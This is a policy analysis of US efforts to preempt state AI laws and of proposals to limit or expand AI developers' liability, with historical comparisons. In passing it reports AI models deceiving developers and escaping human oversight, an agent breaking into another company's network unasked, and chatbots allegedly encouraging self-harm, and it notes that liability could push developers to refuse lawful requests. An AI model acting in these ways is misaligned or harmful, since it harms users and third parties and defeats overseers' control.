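In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that barred states and cities from enforcing almost any law regulating AI for ten years and offered no federal rules in their place. Supporters argued that conflicting state laws would slow innovation, and that a few large Democratic states should not decide AI policy for the whole country.

The sponsors weakened the ban to win votes in the Senate. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) reports that they renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and tied it to new federal broadband grants. They also exempted "generally applicable" laws, which treat AI the same as everything else they cover. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once the ban was clearly going to fail.

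In November, Republicans revived the idea of preempting state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

### The executive order and the White House framework

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

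An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. The OCC could rely on the National Bank Act when it preempted state mortgage laws, but no comparable federal law covers AI. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The privacy group EPIC has contested each of the administration's attempts on these grounds, arguing that no president or agency can erase a state AI law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

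Colorado's AI Act of 2024 has become the test case in court, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. The Act covers AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, housing or health care. As passed, it required developers to document their systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A federal victory in Colorado would settle little about other states' laws, because most of them deal with different subjects and a court would have to consider each separately.

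In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws, which the order could not do. Its framework calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI. States could still enforce general laws on subjects such as fraud and child safety, but could not penalize developers for crimes other people commit with their models. The framework also asks Congress not to create a new AI regulator, which makes it more like the 2025 moratorium than the word "standard" suggests.

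Two days before the framework came out, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, released a draft bill that would write the executive order's single national rulebook into law (Sen. Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Unlike the White House, she wanted developers to accept a new obligation in return, a duty of care to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users (Sen. Blackburn's office, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*). A Senate draft reported in September 2026 also paired an override of state laws with a duty of care. Congress was then far from agreement, and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

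### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, made the most detailed attempt at a trade in June 2026, when they released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government article, the two sponsors praise the work of California, New York and Illinois but argue that AI's risks cross state lines.

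Their draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. In return, large developers would have had to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days, and hire federally licensed independent auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office, states would have kept general laws, laws on how people use AI, and "common law remedies", which include ordinary tort suits.

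Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thinks its override made it harmful on balance. The draft defined "development" broadly enough to include a company's decision that a model is safe to release. No earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could say how courts would read it. Bullock would have accepted an override limited to the subjects the new federal rules covered. The draft's override went further and would have applied to a California law on training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

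The federal rules also had gaps that states could not have filled. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, found that the state laws counted a model deceiving its developer to escape control as a reportable incident, but the federal draft did not.

In July, the sponsors fixed that gap and narrowed the override in a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. The override would have covered only three subjects, stopping states from adding requirements on independent audits, incident reports and disclosure of catastrophic risks. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the bill was meant to displace. The bill would also have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary does not mention an expiry date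 for the override.

Narrowing the bill did not satisfy its critics. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups urged the Senate to set minimum federal requirements and let states go further (ARI 2026). They also asked for binding safety standards, citing incidents that summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight.

On November 19, Trahan published a revised summary that turns the FRONTIER Act's override into such a floor. Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before finding Trahan, has not formally signed on to the new version.

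### Where things stood in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three bills to regulate the most advanced models had been proposed by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override a stronger state law.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Central requirement | Who evaluates the models |
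| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Trahan (D) | Disclosure and audits, with no binding safety standards | Independent organizations |
| MONITOR | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Government approval before release | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Safety standards set by the government | Government staff inside the companies |

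None of these proposals is close to passing. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but by mid-September the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that Congress does not pass before it adjourns in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority. That makes a broad override less likely in 2027, though Trump could veto a bill he considers too strict, so Democrats who want binding standards may have to offer him preemption in exchange for his signature.

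### The case for one national rule

Supporters' most familiar argument is about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, as Broadband Breakfast notes.

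Those assumptions are strong. The federal government collects about 17% of national output in taxes, so $561 billion in revenue would require roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output, nearly 1% of what the American economy is likely to produce in the period. State AI laws would have to be reducing total output by that much for the assumptions to hold.

The laws states have passed are mostly too narrow to do this. CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but only 131 became law. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) reviewed the 107 AI laws of 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and seventeen regulated AI in political advertising. Sixteen states only set up bodies to study AI.

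Compliance costs are an even weaker reason to override the three state laws on frontier models. Those laws have nearly identical disclosure rules, so a developer can reuse most of its documents. They also burden very large companies most. The FRONTIER Act's audit rules, for example, would start with developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If each of the three state laws cost such a company $1 million a year, the total would be less than 1% of its AI spending.

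Costs could grow if more states passed stricter laws that differed more from one another. Illinois already requires audits, and complying with different audit rules in ten states would be a real burden. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 over CCIA's objections. An early override could prevent such conflicts, but Congress would have to guess which ones would arise.

Supporters also object to one state setting policy for everyone else. Vermont did this in 2014 when it required labels on genetically modified food, and national manufacturers did not want to package food separately for one small state. Congress replaced Vermont's rule with a much weaker federal one in 2016, less than a month after Vermont's took effect. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress was right to worry because most experts considered the food safe and about half the states were considering similar rules. They found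 no state setting AI policy for the others in 2025. Colorado's law was unusually broad, but the governor who had signed it wanted changes, and other states had declined to copy it.

The best argument for a federal role is expertise, because judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes scientists and classified information that states don't have. Bullock points out that Illinois lets AI companies choose and pay their own auditors but gives no state agency clear power to write detailed rules for the auditors. Auditors may therefore compete for clients by being lenient. A federal agency could license them and set minimum standards.

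The federal government has also had to improvise, using export controls on June 12, 2026 to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of concerns about its cyberattack capabilities. In practice, this forced the company to withdraw the model altogether. Bullock considers the episode a strong reason for a proper federal law, whether or not the decision was justified.

The need for federal expertise is a reason to pass a federal law, but it doesn't necessarily justify overriding state laws. The three December bills would build that expertise and still let states set stricter requirements. An override is easier to justify where a state rule would interfere with the federal one, for example by requiring a company to publish security details that a federal agency wanted kept secret.

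### How Congress has treated earlier technologies

The Carnegie study finds that when Congress overrides state law, it usually puts a federal rule in its place and seldom takes over a whole subject. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress tends to act after states have begun to pass conflicting laws but before those laws are well established, and that the resulting deals are usually bipartisan. Industry accepts a federal rule because it is more worried about having to follow many state rules.

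Regulation of car pollution followed this path. California set the first emission limits in the early 1960s. Carmakers opposed a national standard until New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules but let California seek permission to keep stricter ones, and carmakers found that they could tolerate two standards.

The moratorium proposed in 2025 was unusual because it would have covered nearly all state AI regulation and replaced it with nothing. It might also have been unconstitutional. The Supreme Court ruled in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress cannot order states not to pass laws, so a preemption law has to regulate private parties. Careful wording could probably have solved this, for example by giving companies a federal right to develop AI free of state rules.

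The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 shows that overriding state laws without replacing them can work. For four decades, a federal board had controlled fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. Congress phased out those controls and barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" so that states could not bring the controls back. Inflation-adjusted fares then fell.

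Bullock argues that the airline law succeeded because it was narrow. Congress had forty years of experience with fare regulation and had decided that no government should do it. The law left in place state rules on airport zoning, lost luggage, and many other matters. It also kept the FAA in charge of safety, so we cannot infer from it what would have happened if Congress had deregulated safety too. The moratorium would have covered safety laws before either the states or Congress had much experience with them.

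### An override with no federal rule

The airline law is the moratorium's closest precedent in form, but the 2004 mortgage rule is a better guide to its likely effect on safety. That rule left lenders subject only to general federal standards, and riskier loans followed. The White House framework would leave AI developers in a similar position because it relies on existing agencies with general powers.

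An AI moratorium in 2025 would probably have reduced safety only slightly at first. Bullock judged that the state laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers, so a moratorium would have removed little. The greater loss would have been the laws states passed later. California passed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote, and the Great American AI Act later copied parts of it almost word for word. If the moratorium had passed, Congress would have had no state model to copy.

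Lawsuits would have continued, at least under the later versions that spared general laws such as negligence. But companies and plaintiffs would have argued for years about which laws were general. Courts have been interpreting the airline law's three nouns since 1978. The Supreme Court has held that the law blocks suits under state consumer protection laws over misleading fare advertisements, but not suits for breaking a contract. Appeals courts still disagree about whether serving drinks counts as a "service".

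The record offers less evidence about exceptions. Congress narrowed the mortgage exemption after a financial crisis, but the airline clause is still in force after 48 years. This may be because passengers got cheaper tickets, while many borrowers lost their homes. If so, a federal law that overrode state AI laws without replacing them would last until a serious accident that people blamed on missing rules.

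Long disputes over scope are almost certain, since all the major shields have produced them. The prediction about safety is much less certain because it rests on one well-measured case from mortgage lending, a very different industry. A bad mortgage usually harms the person who signed it, and economists can count defaults, but a rare AI catastrophe could harm millions of people without having shown up in any earlier statistics.

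### An override with disclosure rules

The first version of the FRONTIER Act resembled the nutrition labeling law of 1990. In the late 1980s many states were considering their own food labels, and manufacturers asked Congress for a single national label. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that state officials feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress won broader support by writing strict rules and letting states enforce them but not change them. The first version of the FRONTIER Act would also have let state attorneys general enforce its federal rules.

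Food labels have led companies to make safer products. Starting in 2006, the FDA required manufacturers to list trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. Many companies changed their recipes rather than print a high number. New York City and California went further and banned trans fats in restaurants, which the labeling law left them free to do. The FDA eventually banned most uses nationwide. Because state and local regulation also contributed, the improvement can't be attributed to labels alone.

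AI safety plans will probably do less than food labels because few customers can judge them. Nobody can easily compare two companies' plans for preventing a model from helping with a cyberattack the way a shopper compares numbers on two packages. Companies can also meet the requirement with very little detail. Bullock describes the plan that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published under California's law as bare and general compared with its competitors' plans. Federal rules could require more detail, and audits could check that a company follows its plan, but an audit would not strengthen a weak plan unless someone could order changes.

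The July bill would have blocked new state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports, but its summary suggests that a state could still have banned the release of a dangerous model. The June draft would have blocked such a ban too, because it defined development to include the decision to release a model. The July bill was therefore the safer of the two, even though it had no stated time limit.

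Courts would probably have to decide whether an injured person can sue over a missing warning. They already treat such suits over pesticides and medical devices as labeling requirements, so a developer could argue that a verdict over an inadequate warning imposes a new disclosure obligation. The June draft preserved common law remedies to prevent this argument. The July summary exempts "generally applicable laws", which should cover negligence but leaves more room for dispute. Adding a phrase to clarify this could avoid years of litigation.

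Exceptions are hard to predict. Congress never restored Vermont's power to label genetically modified food, but it had little reason to, because nobody showed that the food was harmful. The prediction of modest safety benefits deserves moderate confidence. Food labels, pesticide labels and the early state AI laws all suggest that disclosure helps mainly when someone can act on the information.

### An override with binding standards

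No leading bill now combines binding safety standards with an override of state AI laws, but a compromise could easily include both. The SAFE AI draft has the strictest standards, and industry usually asks for protection from state laws in exchange for accepting strict rules. The closest precedents for such a compromise are full FDA review of medical devices and federal licensing of nuclear plants.

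Overriding state AI laws is least dangerous when there is a competent regulator, as Shavell's reasoning would suggest. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear site. The SAFE AI draft would come close to this by placing evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could also require limits on how fast a company's models improve, which no state could realistically supervise.

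A new AI regulator might not be competent for some time. Bullock doubted in July that the Commerce Department would make the work a priority, since Secretary Howard Lutnick had been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress combined that delay with a three-year override beginning on the day of passage, states would be unable to regulate during the first half of the override, when no federal standards were in force. Congress could avoid this by starting the override only when the federal standards take effect.

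Blackburn's duty of care is binding but not specific. As with the OCC's general ban on unfair practices, a company cannot know in advance what the duty requires, and a regulator can usually enforce it only after something has gone wrong. The duty may still do some good if courts apply it to developers as they apply negligence law to everyone else, but it would then add little to existing state tort law.

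Binding federal standards pose the greatest risk of blocking lawsuits, even if Congress doesn't intend to block any. The Supreme Court began blocking suits over medical devices that had passed full federal review 32 years after the device law was enacted. A savings clause, which is meant to preserve the right to sue, helps but may not be enough. Under the federal car safety law of 1966, meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court still blocked a suit over a car without an airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among types of restraint.

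An AI developer could use the same argument if a federal agency approved its model after considering several safety measures and requiring only some of them. This prediction deserves fairly high confidence because it follows from several Supreme Court decisions. Predictions about safety are less certain because they depend mostly on the quality of an agency that doesn't exist yet. Congress has never added an exception restoring the right to sue over fully reviewed medical devices, so states and victims can't count on regaining what they lose to an override.

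### Whether a three-year limit would hold

The June draft's three-year limit was a concession to critics, but there is a good argument for a time limit: it would make Congress revisit the question once it knew more. Bullock compares dividing power over AI between the states and the federal government in advance to furnishing an office building before anyone has drawn the plans. When Americans first got electricity at home, nobody could have known that states would need to license electricians while the federal government regulated wholesale power sales between states.

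But temporary protections often last much longer than planned. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities from placing new taxes on internet access for three years. Its sponsors included Cox and Wyden, who had written Section 230 two years earlier. Congress extended the ban repeatedly. When it lapsed in November 2003, Congress took thirteen months to renew it, then applied the renewal retroactively. Congress made the ban permanent in 2016, and states that had been allowed to keep their existing taxes on internet access lost that exception in 2020.

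Commercial spaceflight has a similar history. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from writing most safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft for eight years, so that the young industry could experiment. The FAA could act only after a design or practice had caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. A Virgin Galactic spacecraft broke up during a test flight in 2014, killing the co-pilot. The next year, Congress extended the ban to 2023, and it has since extended it to January 2028. The ban will then have lasted at least 23 years.

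Neither case matches the AI proposal exactly. The spaceflight law restricts a federal agency, not the states, and passengers must sign a statement accepting the risk. The tax law cost states revenue but did not expose anyone to injury, and few voters wanted to pay more for internet access. An AI override would affect people who never agreed to the risk, and several organized groups already oppose it.

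These laws suggest that industries fight hard to keep a protection once they have it. But the sample is small, even counting the nuclear liability cap, which also outlasted its deadline, and the Y2K Act, which did not. It may also leave out temporary protections that expired quietly, since those would be harder to find.

AI companies would have an unusually strong reason to fight for renewal of the override. Under the June draft, the override would have ended after three years but the federal rules would have continued, so developers would then have faced both federal and state rules. Opponents, though, would only have had to block a renewal, which normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. Renewal still seems somewhat more likely than not, unless a serious accident turned Congress against the industry.

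States could also prepare for the end of an override by passing AI laws that would take effect the day it expired, if the federal law allowed that. Connecticut and Maine once passed food labeling laws that would take effect only if enough other states passed similar ones. An AI law passed in advance would let Congress evaluate a concrete state rule when it voted on renewal, but the industry would also have a specific threat to lobby against.

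## Proposals to limit AI developers' liability and what the record predicts for them

Most of the bills to override state AI laws would still allow ordinary tort suits. Other proposals would limit those suits directly, and AI developers now have good reason to want such limits. Few people had sued over a chatbot's behavior before late 2024. Two years later, there were dozens of such suits, and nine states had filed suits of their own.

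### The lawsuits a shield could stop

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI alleges, under both strict liability and negligence, that the chatbot's design was defective and that the company failed to warn of its dangers. Strict product liability applies only to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes. If a court agrees with OpenAI, the negligence claims can still go ahead. The March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube was also based on negligence, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

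In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. By July there were about two dozen cases. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more.

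Other suits concern attacks by ChatGPT users. Victims and families sued OpenAI in the United States over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's staff flagged the shooter's conversations as dangerous and that company leaders rejected a recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss these cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

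The states' suits rely more on what OpenAI told the public. The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, and eight more states sued on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

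### What judges have decided so far

The most important early ruling came in a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long, intimate exchanges with bots on Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the bots' output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the death.

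The ruling treated Character.AI as a product only where the alleged defect was in the app's design, not in the ideas it expressed (Winston & Strawn, *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*, 2025). Courts drew a similar line in the Snapchat case, where Snap could remove its speed filter without changing anyone's messages. The line is harder to draw for a chatbot because its design affects almost every sentence it produces.

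Google used this difficulty in its defense in May 2026, when it asked a judge to dismiss a suit over the suicide of a man who used its Gemini chatbot. It argued that the claims were really about the bot's words (MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). Much of the evidence in such a case will be transcripts, but a transcript can also be evidence of a design choice, such as training a model to agree with its users.

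Defamation suits over AI output have also survived early challenges. In July 2026, a Delaware court refused to dismiss activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

These rulings show that plaintiffs can survive a motion to dismiss. The plaintiffs could still lose, because a judge deciding that motion assumes their account is true. But a case that survives the motion usually proceeds to discovery.

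### Four ways to limit liability

The proposals differ in which suits they would block and in what a developer would have to do in return.

| Proposal | Suits it would block | What the developer must do | Closest earlier shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House clause (2026) | State claims over other people's unlawful use of a model | Nothing specified | Firearms |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Claims over certain very large disasters | Publish safety documents and avoid recklessness | Emergency vaccines and drugs |
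| RISE Act (2025) | Claims over errors in a professional's work | Publish technical documents and warn professionals | Implant suppliers |
| Certified private governance (2025) | Claims over customers' misuse | Meet a private certifier's standards | Fully reviewed medical devices |

### The White House clause on third parties

The White House's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress stop states from penalizing developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. WilmerHale's *White House Releases National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets this as a bar on imposing liability, while Alston & Bird considers it unclear how much state law the White House meant to displace. "Penalize" might cover only fines and criminal sentences. But if Congress used the word without defining it, developers would argue that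 it includes damages, much as device makers persuaded the Supreme Court that a jury verdict can be a state "requirement."

The closest model for the White House clause is the gun law, which has six exceptions, including one for a seller who supplies a gun to someone likely to misuse it. The clause lists no exceptions, although the framework would separately keep general state laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety. Section 230 is broader in one way, because it covers a user's post whether or not it is unlawful.

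The White House clause would have little effect on most of the coordinated cases against OpenAI, because a person who dies by suicide has not committed a crime against anyone else. It would mainly affect claims over users' attacks on other people. Stein-Erik Soelberg, for example, killed his mother and then himself in 2025, and his estate blames ChatGPT for encouraging his delusions. Courthouse News reported in April 2026 that a federal judge had let the estate's suit run alongside a related state case, without deciding whether OpenAI was at fault. The clause might bar a claim over the mother's death, but it would not bar one over Soelberg's own death, even if both relied on the same conversations.

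There is a good argument for some protection of this kind. A developer cannot reliably tell a novelist's question about poison from a murderer's, and one who publishes a model for anyone to download cannot monitor its use. If developers had to pay for every crime their models helped with, they would refuse many lawful requests, just as the judges in *Zeran* feared that websites would delete lawful posts. They might also report many innocent people. If a company flagged 10,000 accounts a year for violent talk and ten of the users were planning attacks, reporting every flagged account would send police 999 false alarms for each real threat.

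But these are reasons not to make developers pay for every misuse, and negligence law doesn't require that. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's staff identified this user and recommended calling the police. If that is true, the case is about how the company handled a warning, which is a much stronger claim than one based only on providing a chatbot to someone who later committed a crime.

Plaintiffs would therefore probably argue that they were suing over the developer's own conduct rather than the user's crime. The families in *Soto* made this argument about Remington's advertising. Jane Doe's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, filed under that pseudonym, combines product claims with one for negligent entrustment, which means supplying something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. The gun law expressly allows negligent entrustment claims. Under a clause with no exceptions, a court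 would have to decide whether such claims hold the supplier liable for its own conduct or for the user's.

State officials would rely more on deception claims, which the framework seems to allow. Unless Congress barred them from doing so, states could also pass consumer protection laws aimed at AI, as New York passed a nuisance law aimed at guns. No American statute could stop Canadian victims from suing in a Canadian court.

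The clause would probably do little to increase the supply of AI, because developers have kept releasing models while these suits were pending. Its effect on safety is harder to predict, because nobody has measured how the gun law affected safety. Developers would have less financial reason to act on warnings about dangerous users, though the risk of bad publicity would still give them some. Long disputes over the clause's scope are almost certain.

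### Illinois SB 3444 and the largest disasters

A proposal to shield AI developers from liability for catastrophes advanced further in Illinois than in Congress. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February 2026. The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations or cost over $100 million (PPC Land, 2026), a threshold that would probably cover OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

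Developers of the covered models would not have been liable for a "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published a safety protocol and a report on the model before release.

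The protocol had to explain how the developer tested for dangers, what risk thresholds it used and how it protected unreleased models from theft. The protocol did not have to meet a minimum safety standard, and the developer could redact trade secrets and security details. A developer could instead qualify by accepting the European Union's rules for advanced models, or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. PPC Land's list of terms for such an agreement does not include passing the evaluation.

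Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for the bill, arguing that a patchwork of state rules could cause friction "without meaningfully improving safety". That is a reason for uniform safety rules, but not for taking away victims' claims. Anthropic, which the shield would also have protected, opposed the bill. Its spokesman called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). This overstates the bill's reach, because smaller accidents and reckless conduct would still have led to liability.

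The threshold would have given developers more financial reason to prevent some smaller accidents than larger ones. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people and a 0.5% chance of one that kills 1,000. At $10 million per death, the expected harm is $5 million a year from the smaller accident and $50 million from the larger one. Without a shield, a developer that would owe damages for both has more reason to prevent the larger accident. Under SB 3444, a developer that was careless but not reckless would pay only for the smaller one. Preventing that accident could save it up to $5 million a year in expected damages, but preventing the larger one would save it nothing.

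The nuclear liability cap limits payments after a large accident, but victims can still collect up to $16.3 billion. SB 3444 had no fund and no minimum payment, so victims could have received nothing from a developer that was merely careless. In this respect it was closer to the 2005 shield for emergency vaccines and drugs, although that law does have a weak fund.

Even the exception for recklessness might have helped few victims. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company doing something highly dangerous is typically liable whatever its state of mind. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". A plaintiff usually proves recklessness by showing that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it, so a developer that did less to look for dangers might be less likely to be found liable. The required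 testing would have reduced this problem only if the tests were thorough.

Lawsuits would have focused on whether the developer was reckless, and some would have been filed in other states, because a disaster of this size would probably have victims outside Illinois. The bill was also meant to stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Developers could then have asked Congress for the same protection, so the earlier shields do not suggest that federal requirements would have settled the issue of liability.

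Cunningham said in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires independent audits, and OpenAI reportedly came to support it. OpenAI may have cared more about consistent rules than about immunity, or it may have seen that immunity could not pass.

### Safe harbors that developers would have to earn

Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect a developer from liability when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional uses its AI to serve a client and the AI makes a mistake, unless the developer was reckless. In return, the developer would have to publish how it built and tested the model and the instructions that shape its behavior. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures and update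 its documents within 30 days of discovering a new one.

Drug law already works somewhat like this, because a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors. The RISE Act would go further by protecting the developer against design claims. A radiologist can catch some of a model's mistakes, but only the developer can make the model produce fewer of them. The developer should have a reason besides sales to release a version that would halve the errors.

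Lawsuits would shift to the professionals, as some suits over old planes shifted to repair shops and flight schools. Doctors might then check the AI's work more carefully, as aircraft owners seem to have become more careful once they could not sue the manufacturer. This would help patients, but the aircraft study is only a rough guide because pilots had their own lives at stake. Doctors' insurers would probably charge more, and some doctors might stop using an AI that would have helped their patients.

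The implant suppliers' case supports the RISE Act better than any other earlier case. The developer of a general-purpose model might earn very little from one hospital's software and refuse to sell to hospitals if it could be liable for every misdiagnosis. But the 1998 law protected only suppliers that took no part in designing the implant. A company that trains a model specifically for diagnosis is more like the implant maker than a supplier such as DuPont.

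Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a broader trade in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private organizations to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Developers could choose whether to join. Certification would protect a developer from tort suits over customers' misuse of its AI for as long as the developer kept it. The government could also revoke the license of an organization that did its job badly.

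This proposal fits the economic case for shields better than the White House clause does, because a developer would have to meet a standard before getting protection. Private organizations might also update their standards faster than a legislature or agency, but they might compete for developers by being lenient. The OCC had a similar conflict of interest, since banks paid its fees and could choose a different regulator. The nuclear industry's private inspectors at INPO did better, but they had a strong federal regulator and an insurer that could require membership for coverage.

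Ball's design would probably produce fewer disputes than SB 3444, because a judge can check whether a company had a valid certificate more easily than whether it was reckless. Its effect on safety would depend on how often the government revoked certifiers' licenses. Revoking a license would be hard once several large companies relied on the same certifier, since they might all lose their protection at once.

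### Bills that would expand liability

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. It would also create a federal right to sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about what a system can do. Developers could not use terms of service to make customers waive these claims, and states could pass stronger protections. A House draft from October 2026 would also make it easier to sue.

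The SAFE AI draft would expand liability in a different area by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This matters more as companies deploy agents. If an agent breaks into another company's network without being asked to, the victim has no criminal user to sue and may find it hard to prove which precaution a careful developer would have taken. The eight states' complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about such an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

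Congress could pass both the SAFE AI rule and the White House clause, because they mostly cover different events even though they seem to be opposites. The rule concerns models that act in ways nobody intended, and the clause concerns people who deliberately misuse models. If it did, courts would have to sort out the cases in between, such as an agent that commits a serious crime while following a vague instruction to make money.

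Some state proposals would go further than ordinary negligence law. Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil also proposes that courts add punitive damages after accidents that could easily have been much worse, to deter disasters too large for a company to pay for.

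Suppose, for example, that a type of failure might cause a $200 billion disaster, but the developer could pay only $100 billion. If the same failure causes 100 small accidents for every disaster, charging the developer an extra $1 billion in damages for each small accident would make up the missing $100 billion. But nobody knows the ratio. If it were 1,000 to one, the developer would pay ten times too much in extra damages, and if a dangerous failure caused no small accidents first, the developer would pay nothing extra.

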